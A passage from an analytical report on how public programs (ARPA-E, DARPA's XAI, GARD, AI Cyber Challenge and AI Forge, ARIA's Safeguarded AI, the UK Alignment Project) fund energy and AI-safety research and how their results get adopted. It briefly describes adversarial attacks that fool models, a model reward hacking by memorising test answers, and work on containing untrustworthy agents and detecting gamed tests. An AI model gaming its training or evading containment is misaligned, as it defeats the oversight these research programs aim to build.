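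Certification was probably not the only problem. The orders were worth less than 2 percent of the planned factory's cost, and Natron had to compete with Chinese sodium-ion producers and with lithium batteries that large companies already made in very large volumes. Grist, an environmental news site, blames Donald Trump's reelection for reducing investors' interest in electric vehicles. That may have made investors more cautious about all batteries, but it explains Natron's trouble only partly at most, because Natron sold mainly to industrial customers.

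### Fervo Energy

Fervo drills very deep wells and uses the Earth's heat to generate electricity. ARPA-E was supporting it by 2019. After several successful demonstration projects, the company went public in 2026, and it has been making deals with Google to supply data centers in Nevada. The deals are better evidence of adoption than the stock listing, because Google wants to use the electricity.

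Demand seems to have helped Fervo more than Natron. Data centers need electricity around the clock, which solar and wind power alone cannot provide. They can also use geothermal electricity without changing their equipment. Natron's customers had to trust a new chemistry and a new manufacturer when lithium batteries were already available. Demand alone was not enough for Fervo, which still needed money for its demonstration projects. Two companies are too few to show how often demand or funding decides the outcome.

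### ARPA-E in 2026

Congress gave ARPA-E $460 million in fiscal year 2025. For 2026, the Trump administration requested $200 million, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), but Congress provided $350 million. The administration again requested about $200 million for 2027, which would cut project funding by 48 percent, from $310 million to $160 million, according to the department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The larger SCALEUP program that the National Academies proposed would cost three-quarters of that project budget.

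The agency has also changed what it funds. In April 2026 it committed $135 million to fusion power over 18 months, about as much as it had spent on fusion since 2014 (Nuclear News, *ARPA-E commits $135 million for fusion commercialization*, 2026). In June it announced $72 million for critical minerals and magnets (Edwards, *DOE's ARPA-E Unveils $72M for Critical Minerals, Magnet R&D Projects*, 2026). The 2027 budget request would focus the agency on the administration's priorities, including AI, fusion fuels and critical minerals.

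The National Academies partly agreed with the new direction. The reviewers thought ARPA-E could leave solar panels and lithium batteries to others, because both have become so cheap, and work on harder problems. They suggested fusion, seasonal energy storage, and making steel and cement without carbon emissions. These technologies could take decades to reach the market, and many would require expensive plants before companies could sell anything.

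In December 2026 ARPA-E launched FASTER, which aims to decide more quickly on grants for exploratory research outside its established programs. *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies* (Patel, 2026) describes it as a way to find new technologies and scientific talent. FASTER should help researchers start sooner, but the companies that emerge from their work will still need funding to build factories.

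## DARPA's programs on explainable, robust and secure AI

DARPA's AI programs produced software, which needs no factory, so they avoided the cost that stopped Natron. Three of them released code that anyone can copy for free. The first funded work on AI systems that explain their decisions, the second on systems that withstand deliberate deception, and the third on AI that finds and repairs security flaws in other software. A Pentagon testing office took over tools from the first two, but there is little sign that the military uses the defenses that the second program was mainly meant to produce. The third program's systems found real flaws, mostly while DARPA was paying their developers to search for them. In 2026 DARPA and a partner agency began a new program with goals close to those of alignment research.

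### Explainable AI, 2017 to 2021

A neural network makes decisions using millions of numbers learned in training, and nobody can tell the reason for a decision by reading them. DARPA started its Explainable AI program (XAI) in May 2017 to give users such reasons. According to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), the intended users included an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of a system's alerts to pursue, and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission and needs to know when it will fail.

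Eleven teams from universities and companies tried three approaches:

- change a neural network so that it learns features people can understand, or train a second network to explain the first;
- use models whose structure people can follow, such as models of cause and effect;
- treat the system as a sealed box, vary what goes in, and work out a simpler model from what comes out.

DARPA expected the most accurate methods to be the hardest to explain. It illustrated this trade-off with a graph, but the graph was notional.

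A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation and helped the Naval Research Laboratory plan tests with human users. Users would do a task with an AI system that gave full explanations, partial ones or none, and with a standard system that could not produce explanations. The researchers would measure users' satisfaction, ability to predict the system's behavior and success at the task, and whether they trusted the system only when they should.

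These measures can give different results. Suppose a system labels 100 video clips and gets 80 right. An analyst who accepts every label is also right 80 times. If explanations help the analyst catch 15 of the 20 errors but also lead the analyst to reject 5 correct labels, the analyst is right 90 times. If the explanations are only persuasive, the analyst may like the system better and still be right 80 times.

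When Gunning and Aha wrote, the evaluations were still under way, but one team, led by the research institute SRI International, had found in initial studies that explanations substantially improved users' performance. The teams worked mainly with public image collections, driving simulators and games such as StarCraft II, so even after a clear success their methods would have needed more work before analysts could use them.

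DARPA put off deciding who would adopt the results of its explainable AI program. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the program would end by delivering a library of software modules that others could then refine for defense or commercial use.

### From image models to language models

XAI ended in 2021, according to XAITK, the website for the program's toolkit. The toolkit was not built for large language models, which came into wide use soon afterwards. It produces saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model's decision. If a model recognizes a truck mainly by the road beneath it, the map will highlight the road.

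Saliency was the dominant way to interpret image models when Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, according to *Mechanistic?* (2024), a history of the field. Mechanistic researchers try to work out what a network computes internally. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) says the field turned to this work as large general models arrived, because researchers wanted to know what the models had learned, not only why they gave a particular output. Many of the methods came from people already studying language. One example in *Mechanistic?* is probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to detect what a network's internal states represent.

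XAI did fund research on language models, however. The acknowledgements of *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) list an XAI contract, a second DARPA program and an alignment grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The researchers wanted to find where a language model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They scrambled the model's representation of the name "Space Needle" so that it no longer gave the right answer, then restored its internal states one at a time to see which ones recovered the answer.

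To check that they had found the right place in the model, the researchers edited it to insert false facts, for example that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. On GPT-J, the larger of two models, the change persisted in 99 percent of tests with reworded prompts. The model still favored the right answer in 79 percent of tests about related subjects, compared with 83 percent before the edit. Ordinary retraining also inserted the false facts, but it reduced that figure to 10 percent.

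The technique edited one fact at a time, and the researchers did not intend it for training large models. The paper shows that XAI helped pay for early work on the insides of language models, a useful result that a count of toolkits would not include. It does not show that a frontier developer adopted a method from the program.

### GARD, 2019 to 2024

An attacker can sometimes fool a model by changing its input in a way that would not fool a person. In an example from DARPA (2019), someone altered a stop sign so that a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) that a carefully designed sticker might make a model mistake a tank for a school bus.

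DARPA created Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) because existing defenses for AI models worked only against particular attacks, and researchers kept inventing stronger attacks. GARD's teams were supposed to find out what makes models vulnerable in general and then build defenses against whole categories of attack.

DARPA's *GARD* lists four products that the teams made public:

- **Armory**, a testbed in which researchers run attacks against a defense under repeatable conditions;
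- **the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)**, a library of attacks and defenses;
- **APRICOT**, a dataset for studying how well physical stickers fool systems that detect objects;
- **a self-study collection from Google Research**, with "test dummies" that represent common approaches to defense.

All four help researchers test defenses, and ART also supplies some. IBM had started ART before GARD, and DARPA (2021) described GARD's work on it as an effort to mature the library and make it a standard. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, GARD's manager, Draper, said the intended users were developers in the military, the rest of government and the private sector. GARD therefore had very many possible adopters, but none had promised to use a defense.

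### The office that took over the tools

In March 2024 Turek announced that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools and capabilities to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon had formed in 2022 to speed up its use of AI. Turek called the office a natural transition partner because it could spread a tool across the department. The timing mattered because the Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025.

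CDAO already had a program to receive such tools, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) places JATIC between researchers and the offices that buy equipment for the military services. Those offices had "huge interest and demand to employ AI" but lacked expertise and central investment. JATIC pays to make research software more mature and easier to use, work that often falls into the valley of death.

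Three tools from the two DARPA programs were on JATIC's list, and each needed more work:

| Tool | Use | Work after or alongside DARPA's program |
|---|---|---|
| XAI Toolkit | Shows which parts of an image influenced a model | The software company Kitware built the first version in a one-year follow-on, and later work for JATIC made it part of the military's test software |
| Armory | Measures how well models and defenses withstand attacks | Two Six Technologies copied the GARD version and changed it radically |
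| ART | Supplies attacks and defenses | JATIC offers a smaller selection called HEART, with guides and an interface for people who write little code |

Kitware, a member of one of the original XAI teams, won a $1.7 million Pentagon contract for AI testing software. In *CDAO JATIC* (2024), it announced another $2.2 million for a year's work on the toolkit and a second product. According to Two Six Technologies' *Armory open-source strategy*, the company began the JATIC version of Armory in 2023, while GARD was still supporting the old one. Because of this overlap, it did not have to break up its team and wait for a new budget.

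The handover to JATIC is good evidence of transition but weaker evidence of routine use. In November 2024, Kitware still described wider adoption across the department as a goal. JATIC started with models that classify images and detect objects, so its early tools offered little help with language models. CDAO's *Analytic Tools* still lists JATIC among the office's products, so it has at least lasted.

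ART has also found users outside government. LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's AI branch, hosts the library and has promoted it to "graduated" status, which it describes as a sign of maturity and large-scale adoption. Linux Foundation data show contributors from 126 organizations but only three active maintainers who can accept changes, and a median response time of 30 days. DARPA is only partly responsible for the library's success, as with the seL4 kernel.

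### Why tests spread more easily than defenses

There is much less evidence that anyone uses GARD's defenses. Turek called them "state-of-the-art" and said that DARPA had developed some of the algorithms with Google researchers. But neither he nor CDAO, in its presentation, named a military system that uses any of the defenses. This is only weak evidence that none does, because the military may not want to reveal its protections and the presentation was about testing. Still, the testing tools had a known adopter that paid to develop them further, and no similar adopter is known for the defenses.

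A test is probably easier to adopt than a defense because it doesn't change the model. CDAO can run Armory on a finished model and report how often attacks succeed. To add a defense, the developer may have to retrain the model or change how it handles every input, then check whether it has become slower or less accurate. A new attack may also defeat the defense, whereas the maintainers of a testing library could add that attack to the library and make it more valuable.

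Adopting a test makes a model safer only if someone acts on the result. For example, a buyer who refuses a model that mistakes tanks for school buses gives the developer a reason to look for a defense.

### The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

DARPA's next large project on AI and security was a contest with $29.5 million in total prize money (DARPA, 2024). The teams built systems that use large language models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The systems had to work without human help on real projects written in C and Java, according to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest.

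The organizers planted flaws in the code. Teams earned points for finding a flaw, proving that it existed and repairing it correctly, with credit for speed and accuracy, according to the security company Trail of Bits (2025). Team Atlanta, which combined engineers from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the final in August 2025 and received $4 million. Trail of Bits came second and won $3 million.

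| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77% or 86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (61% or 68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The final has two sets of percentages because the organizers published two totals. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 planted flaws, while *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, from ARPA-H, DARPA's counterpart for health research, counts 63 challenges. DARPA uses the higher percentages on its results page but mistakenly describes 68 percent as the share of discovered flaws that the teams repaired. The teams repaired 43 of the 54 flaws they found, or 80 percent. Results improved greatly in one year under either total.

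The real flaws are more persuasive evidence because nobody had planted them for the systems to find. Six were in C and 12 were in Java, and the maintainers of one project had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws. The teams produced repairs for 11 of the flaws, all in Java, and three of those repairs came without a demonstration that triggered the flaw.

DARPA's best-known figure is the average cost of $152 per successful task. It compares this with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a "task" in the contest could mean demonstrating a flaw, repairing one, assessing a reported flaw, or a bundle of these, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. The finalists spent $359,000 on computing, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found, planted and real.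 That is 33 times the $152 figure. It is still cheap for finding a serious flaw and often repairing it, though it leaves out the cost of developing the systems.

AI companies supplied the contest, and open-source maintainers were the intended adopters. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave technical support and $350,000 in model credits, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). Microsoft and the Linux Foundation's security group also helped the organizers.

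### After the prizes

Teams had to agree to publish their systems as open source before they could compete in the final and accept prizes. DARPA released four of the seven finalists' systems immediately and promised to release the other three within weeks.

Publishing a system does not mean that maintainers will use it, and they have good reason to be careful with repairs from strangers. Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) describes how "Jia Tan", an online contributor, tried to plant a backdoor in XZ Utils, a tool included in several versions of Linux.

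DARPA and ARPA-H therefore set aside another $1.4 million to get the systems into use. According to Cybersecurity Dive, each finalist could earn up to $200,000 by using its system on important software. Each project could earn a team at most $10,000, so a team had to help at least 20 projects to earn the full amount. DARPA reviewed the teams' plans and tracked how they worked with maintainers. When the payments ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 pieces of software.

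This money, about 5 percent of the prize total, was sensibly spent. It kept the inventors working after the contest and gave them a reason to deal with the people who would have to accept their repairs. The 83 flaws show that the systems are useful outside a competition, but they are weaker evidence of adoption because DARPA paid the finalists to run the systems themselves. The figures cover only the paid period and do not show how many maintainers now run a finalist's system on their own.

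General-purpose AI models have meanwhile become good at finding and exploiting flaws, which Anthropic cited as a reason for its verification project. A maintainer who can use one of these models may see little need to install a system designed around the models of 2025. General models also overtook part of the plan for ARIA's Safeguarded AI program.

The contest's software could still be useful with newer general-purpose models. Fees for language models made up only $82,000 of the finalists' $359,000 in computing costs. Much of the rest probably paid for running the target programs to confirm flaws and check repairs, which people will need to do however good the model is. But there is too little evidence from 2026 to tell whether maintainers are combining the contest's software with these models or using the models alone.

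Kathleen Fisher, who had started HACMS and led DARPA's Information Innovation Office at the time of the final, emphasized a different result, saying the contest had "fundamentally changed our understanding of what is possible" in finding and fixing flaws automatically. If she is right, other developers may have learned from the demonstration without using the winning code.

### AI Forge

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which called for DARPA to lead a new program on AI interpretability, control and robustness. As Breaking Defense reported, the plan argued that language models are hard to use where lives are at stake because even experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer.

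DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced the program that followed, AI Forge, on June 1, 2026. They developed it with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In January 2026 they had brought eight frontier AI companies together with the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies to agree on research problems. The result was DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide that sets out 15 challenges for university teams, five in each of the three fields. The program is supposed to give the universities access to the computing power and models that such research needs.

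Some of the challenges address weaknesses in earlier work. DARPA now objects that many interpretability methods show only that a feature mattered, which is true of saliency maps. It wants methods that identify the internal cause of a decision and predict what the model will do under stress. It also warns that automated explanations can be fluent but unfaithful to the model's reasoning. One of XAI's approaches, training a second network to explain the first, carries this risk.

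DARPA's definition of AI control, techniques for building systems that reliably carry out human intent, is close to the usual meaning of alignment. But the 15 challenges would lead to very different kinds of products. The last column below is an inference from the access that each product would require:

| Challenge | Possible result | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Explain failures that develop over many steps | Tools that monitor and record behavior without looking inside the model | Any agency or company that runs the system |
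| Contain AI agents that may not be trustworthy | Secure environments that limit an agent's actions and access to data | Any organization that runs the agent |
| Predict how agents will perform in real use | Changing tests that agents cannot easily recognize or game | Buyers, testers and developers |
| Find the internal causes of decisions | Methods for examining a model's mechanisms | Developers, and others who have access to a model's internals |
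| Make models recognize uncertainty and ask for help | Changes to training or to the model itself | Mainly the model's developer |
| Resist poisoned training data | New training methods | The model's developer |

The Pentagon could adopt the first three itself, as CDAO did with GARD's testing tools. For the last two, it would have to either persuade a frontier developer to change a model or train an open model itself.

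DARPA's web page for the program, *AI Forge*, names industry and federal agencies as the expected adopters. The program's hypothesis is that early research companies can share before competing over products will speed up adoption. The January workshop let the companies help choose the problems, and GAO found that this kind of collaboration helps. But the guide does not commit any company to using the results.

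DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff. If so, a company may have just as little reason to adopt a solution that a university has found. DARPA hopes that early research will reduce the risk enough for companies to invest, which could work where technical uncertainty is the main obstacle. Where customers will not pay, as with CHERI, the government could require the improvement in the AI systems it buys. One challenge, to develop robustness tests credible enough to support decisions about certification and deployment, could help with this.

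The guide gives no budget, and there appears to be no public total. Griffin (2026), in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, a blog post for grant seekers, puts each project at $750,000 to $3 million. If that is correct, one project for each challenge would cost between $11 million and $45 million in total. DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months to keep up with the field, whereas XAI followed its 2016 plan for four years.

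The program began with a request for universities to submit descriptions of their capabilities by June 22. According to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, the answers would shape a call for short proposals, followed by a first "Pitch Day". On August 26, 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the website of the program's research forum, reported 129 participating institutions but no open challenges, active projects or published results.

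## ARIA's Safeguarded AI program and its change of plan

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million program that Britain's ARIA started in 2024. It originally aimed to let powerful AI act only when a mathematical proof shows that the risk is acceptably low. That plan required frontier developers to change how they release their models, and ARIA had no power to make them do so. Between November 2025 and May 2026, ARIA cancelled two large parts of the program and shifted its effort to open-source tools and cybersecurity. The program is due to end in late 2027.

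### The gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, the program's first director, thought that testing could not show a powerful model to be safe. Developers test a model by giving it a long list of questions or asking skilled people to provoke it into bad behavior. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argued that testers learn something when they find a problem but very little when they find none, because users will later try things that the testers did not. He wanted a guarantee covering every situation that could plausibly arise where the AI operates. HACMS had produced proofs about software, but Dalrymple wanted proofs about physical systems run by AI, where the outcome also depends on weather, machines and people.

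His design puts a gatekeeper between the AI and the system it controls. The gatekeeper needs a mathematical model of that system, a specification that limits the probability of harm, and a certificate, which is evidence that the AI's behavior stays within the limit. AI does most of the work by helping experts write the model and searching for the certificate, while people audit the model and the specification. A simple program can check the certificate, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. If the AI cannot show that its preferred action is safe, control passes to a backup controller that performs less well but has stronger guarantees.

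### A power-grid example

Dalrymple named electricity grids as a possible first use. In a much simplified example with invented numbers, an AI system schedules a town's power for the next hour.

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Model | Demand is at most 900 megawatts (MW). Wind supplies at least 100 MW. Five gas plants supply 200 MW each, and each has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during the hour, independently of the others. A full battery can supply another 200 MW. |
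| Specification | The chance of a power shortage during the hour must be at most 1 in 100,000. |
| First proposal | Switch off one gas plant and sell the battery's charge to another region. |
| Second proposal | Switch off one gas plant and keep the battery full. |

The first proposal leaves four gas plants and the wind farm, which together supply exactly 900 MW. If any plant fails, the town runs short. The chance of that could be about 4 in 1,000, or 400 times the limit, so the AI cannot produce a valid certificate and the gatekeeper blocks the action.

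Under the second proposal, the town has 1,100 MW available, enough that a shortage requires at least two plants to fail. Four plants make six pairs, and each pair has at most a one in a million chance of failing together. The total risk is therefore at most 6 in a million, below the limit of 10 in a million. The certificate sets out these steps, the checker confirms that each one follows from the model, and the gatekeeper allows the action. If the AI had found no acceptable plan, the backup controller would have kept all five plants running.

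The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. A cold spell can freeze the gas supply and stop several plants at once. If all the plants always failed together, the real risk of the second proposal would be 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times the limit. The checker would still accept the certificate because failures are independent in the model, so an engineer who knows the grid has to catch the mistake.

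### From one demonstration to every developer

Proving one grid safe would not make AI in general much safer, but Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would start a chain of decisions by other people.

| Step | Who had to act |
|---|---|
| Build the tools and train AI to use them | ARIA's teams, starting from a frontier model that they could retrain |
| Show that a gatekeeper is valuable in a real industry | A company or public operator willing to rely on it |
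| Build a scientific consensus that the approach is practical for powerful AI | Researchers outside the program |
| Agree to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | Governments and frontier developers, including rivals |
| Change how models reach users | Frontier developers |

ARIA could pay for the first step and part of the second. It also prepared for the second step early. After feedback on his first draft, Dalrymple moved up the call for industrial teams so that the teams could tell the toolmakers what they needed. DARPA's diamond program had left such questions until the plates were ready. One of ARIA's industrial teams, led by the startup HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

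The fourth step was the hardest, because a developer or country that accepts limits on its AI may lose to a rival that does not. Dalrymple analyzed this as a game between two players. Each can take the safe path or develop AI in the ordinary way. A player on the safe path earns only a fraction *a* of the ordinary profits for *T* years, and full profits once the dangerous period is over. If *g* is the value today of £1 received a year from now, the safe path is worth

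*g*^*T* + *a*(1 − *g*^*T*)

as a share of what ordinary development is worth if it goes well. Dalrymple used an interest rate of 5.33 percent, which makes *g* about 0.95.

| | Years on the safe path | Share of profits in those years | Value of the safe path |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people believed in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% |
| What they would believe after a successful program | 13 | 6% | 54% |
| What Dalrymple expected to be true after a successful program | 10 | 17% | 66% |

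Suppose that ordinary development has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster and the safe path has almost none. A player who breaks the agreement will almost certainly win the race but still faces that risk, so cheating is worth about 50 percent. Keeping the agreement is better if the safe path is worth 54 or 66 percent, and worse if it is worth 23 percent. Even at 66 percent, keeping the agreement is better only if each player expects the other to keep it too.

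The result depends heavily on how dangerous the players think AI is. If they think the chance of disaster is 10 percent, cheating is worth about 90 percent, and no demonstration on a power grid would raise the safe path's value that far. The program could try to show that gatekeepers work quickly and earn money, but it also needed governments and developers to share Dalrymple's view of the danger.

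### What ARIA cancelled

ARIA first cut the program's machine learning work. In April 2025 its *Safeguarded AI* (2025) invited organizations to compete for the job of training AI to build models, find certificates and control physical systems safely. Up to five teams would have three and a half months to write full proposals. One nonprofit would then receive £18 million to do the work from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027.

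In November 2025 Dalrymple stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. He told ARIA in an interview that he would probably have chosen no team, because he now expected general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary abilities without a dedicated project. When he mentioned this, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. It had originally planned to spend £14.2 million on the software platform and its user interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

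Early in 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of industrial applications, in which teams would have used AI in physical systems with safety guarantees. The first-phase teams could finish their projects, and a few might get extensions. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the beginning, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

The new plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, appeared in May 2026 and gives two reasons for the changes. AI had advanced faster than the program expected, and a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program would therefore try to make society more resilient to dangerous AI.

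ARIA's program page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a more specific reason for cancelling the industrial phase. The original plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had disproved this. A safer way of deploying AI reduces the danger much less if anyone can use an equally powerful model without those safeguards.

### Stopping early and losing the route to developers

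ARPA-style agencies give their managers freedom partly so they can end work that no longer makes sense, and the machine-learning decision is a good example. Dalrymple's forecast has held up well for software. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026), a letter inviting applications, describes how a team used general-purpose AI, with no special training in proofs, to translate the widely used compression library zlib into the proof language Lean, then proved that decompressing a file always returns the original data. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs for 123 libraries also came from a general model. A nonprofit that started in early 2026 could have spent much of its £18 million building an ability that anyone can now buy.

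However, the team that won the award would also have trained controllers for physical systems and certified their safety, in addition to working on proofs about software. A model that can verify a compression library may still be unable to certify a neural network that runs a power grid, so progress in software does not show that the work on physical systems was unnecessary.

ARIA cancelled the industrial trials mainly because they no longer served the larger purpose of changing how developers deploy AI. Faster AI progress is a weaker explanation, since better models should make a trial on a grid or a supply chain easier to run, and an operator would still want to see one before relying on the system. The industrial teams had funding to study their customers and draft models, but lost the chance to compete for funding to build and test a working system. They faced a valley of death within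 a single program because the funder changed its goal between the two stages.

The original program also lost its route to adoption by frontier developers. None had committed to adopting its work, because the plan was to persuade them after the demonstration. The Pentagon's head of research had won the Air Force's support for the stealth aircraft, but ARIA had no superior who could do the same with a private company, possibly in another country. The program would probably never have started if Dalrymple had waited for a commitment, so the gamble was defensible. However, ARIA had the least influence over adoption, which was the most important step for alignment.

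The field may overtake any public program on AI. Dalrymple published his first plan in February 2024, and the machine-learning work would have begun almost two years later. That is not especially slow for a public funder, but several generations of AI models can appear in that time. A funder can reduce the risk by paying for things that become more useful as AI improves, such as a proof checker, since better models would produce more proofs to check. A specially trained proof-writing model, by contrast, loses its value when a general model does the job better.

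### The tools, and AI companies as users

ARIA now wants a set of open-source tools that lets many AI agents build and check proofs at the same time. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory work is meant to produce a single dissertation-length document that defines a common language for models, specifications and certificates. Other teams are building a database that accepts a claim only if it comes with its proof, and interfaces that help people find mistakes in a specification.

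Ammann expects the program's teams to produce verified systems that people can use, others to build on the tools, and the results to change what experts and standards bodies think is possible. The last of these keeps part of the original hope of building a consensus, but doesn't require developers to put their models behind gatekeepers.

Dalrymple suggested another way to reach developers. AI companies want difficult new tasks for training their next models, and the open tools could supply them. A company might ask a model to write a firewall and prove that it is secure, then reward the model only if the checker accepts the proof.

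Dalrymple argued that this would make reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the job properly, harder. Suppose a company trains a model to write a sorting program and scores the program on 20 test lists. The model could get full marks with a program that stores the 20 answers, but it could not prove that this program sorts every list. It might still exploit a careless specification.

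AI companies have a commercial reason to use such tasks, because customers want models that write reliable code. Phone makers had no such reason to adopt CHERI. But for the same reason, an AI company could adopt the tools purely to make its models more capable.

The software that these models write would probably become safer. The case that the models themselves would behave better is much weaker, because a proof about a firewall doesn't show whether the model that wrote the firewall would deceive its users or help a criminal. A model that has fewer chances to cheat in training might cheat less elsewhere, but Dalrymple offered no experiment to show this. A developer could check by training two copies of a model on the same programming tasks, scoring one with tests and the other with proofs, and then comparing how often each cheats on unfamiliar tasks. Until someone does this, it is safer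 to assume that training on proofs mainly adds capability.

Some of that capability could help attackers, since a model that reasons well about code may also be good at finding flaws in it. Dalrymple warned in 2024 that the machine-learning work could make misuse considerably easier. He wanted it done in a secure organization, with a board that would approve releases only if the expected benefits to humanity substantially exceeded the risks. AI developers are now building much of the same capability, and they decide when to release it.

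The program also depends more on alignment research done elsewhere. Ammann writes that the help ARIA can get from AI will depend on how aligned and reliable the models are, and that the program will keep asking whether frontier models are likely to remain steerable through 2030. A checker can reject a bad proof, but it cannot detect that a specification written with an AI's help is wrong.

### The cybersecurity call of 2026

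On May 20, 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) offered £20 million to teams that would use AI to build and verify important security software. ARIA argues that defenders can permanently defeat attackers. An attacker who can only send data to a computer has to make the computer's software do something its designers did not intend, and a proof can rule that out.

This argument excludes phishing, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical attacks. ARIA estimates that purely technical attacks account for 30 to 40 percent of cyberattack costs, so most of the costs would remain even if software were perfect.

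ARIA planned to give three to six building teams about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and a separate team of attackers £2 million to £3 million. The teams work in eight-week cycles. The builders spend six weeks building and verifying a component, the attackers spend a week trying to break it, and the builders spend the last week studying the results and choosing a new target with ARIA.

The short cycles are a sensible response to the risk of being overtaken, because a team can move to something harder as soon as AI makes its current target easy. They suit software better than they suit the original industrial projects. A team can finish part of a login server in six weeks, but a grid operator would need much longer to test a new controller.

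ARIA's suggested targets include SSH, the standard way for administrators to log in to remote computers, and the software that runs AI models for users. A frontier developer might want a proof about the second, since it could help show that outsiders cannot steal a model or read a customer's conversations. This would improve security but would not change how the model behaves.

The call gives adoption more attention than most of the DARPA programs did:

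- ARIA judges teams partly on how likely their software is to reach real users, and rejects projects with no plausible route.
- It prefers components that operators can add to old systems without redesigning them.
- It introduces teams to the operators of critical infrastructure, and may give extra money to a team that is ready to deploy.
- If a team takes no steps toward sale or deployment within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require an open license.

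The last rule prevents a team from shelving useful software, but ARIA cannot make a water company install it. The teams must also publish their specifications and proofs, so a buyer can have them checked independently.

By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and on protecting code used by millions of Android devices. Eight building teams at the lowest planned grant would use up the whole £20 million, leaving nothing for the attack team. Either the eight projects include that team, or ARIA has made smaller grants or added money. According to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA is still accepting applications from building teams and reviews them every quarter.

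ARIA has not yet announced results from the eight projects. The first cycle was not due to finish until late October, and the work runs until November 2027. The finished software and its proofs will need maintenance after that. Ammann's list of questions the program still has to answer includes the upkeep of the open tools and the path from verified software to everyday use.

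## The Alignment Project: a public fund that AI companies help pay for

The Alignment Project is a £27 million fund for research on alignment methods. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched it in July 2025. Its partners include ARIA, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, so unlike Safeguarded AI, it has an early connection to frontier developers. But none of these companies has publicly promised to test or use the results, and there is no documented case of a developer adopting one by December 2026.

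### How the fund grew

The fund began with just over £15 million, which was a lot of money for the field. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists three kinds of support: grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and venture capital for startups.

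Applicants had six weeks to send a first proposal. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 of the applications. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, wrote on social media that about 100 were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short.

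On February 20, 2026, the government announced another £12 million from new backers, along with the first 60 projects, in eight countries. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. An even split of the £27 million would give each project £450,000, but some receive much less. Four Canadian teams get $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year, according to CIFAR's *Four new Canadian research projects join the UK-led international AI Alignment Project*.

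| Company | Known contribution |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to £5 million in cloud credits, from the start |
| Anthropic | A backer from the start, with no published amount; Transformer reported that it would help supply computing |
| OpenAI | £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about a fifth of the total, from February 2026 |
| Microsoft | A backer from February 2026, with no published amount |

Google DeepMind does not back the fund, but one of its researchers sits on the advisory board, and the company has a separate research agreement with the UK AI Security Institute.

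### The missing second round

The UK government promised a second round in the summer of 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, but the UK AI Security Institute later dropped that plan. The fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, gives no reason. It now states that applications are closed and that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

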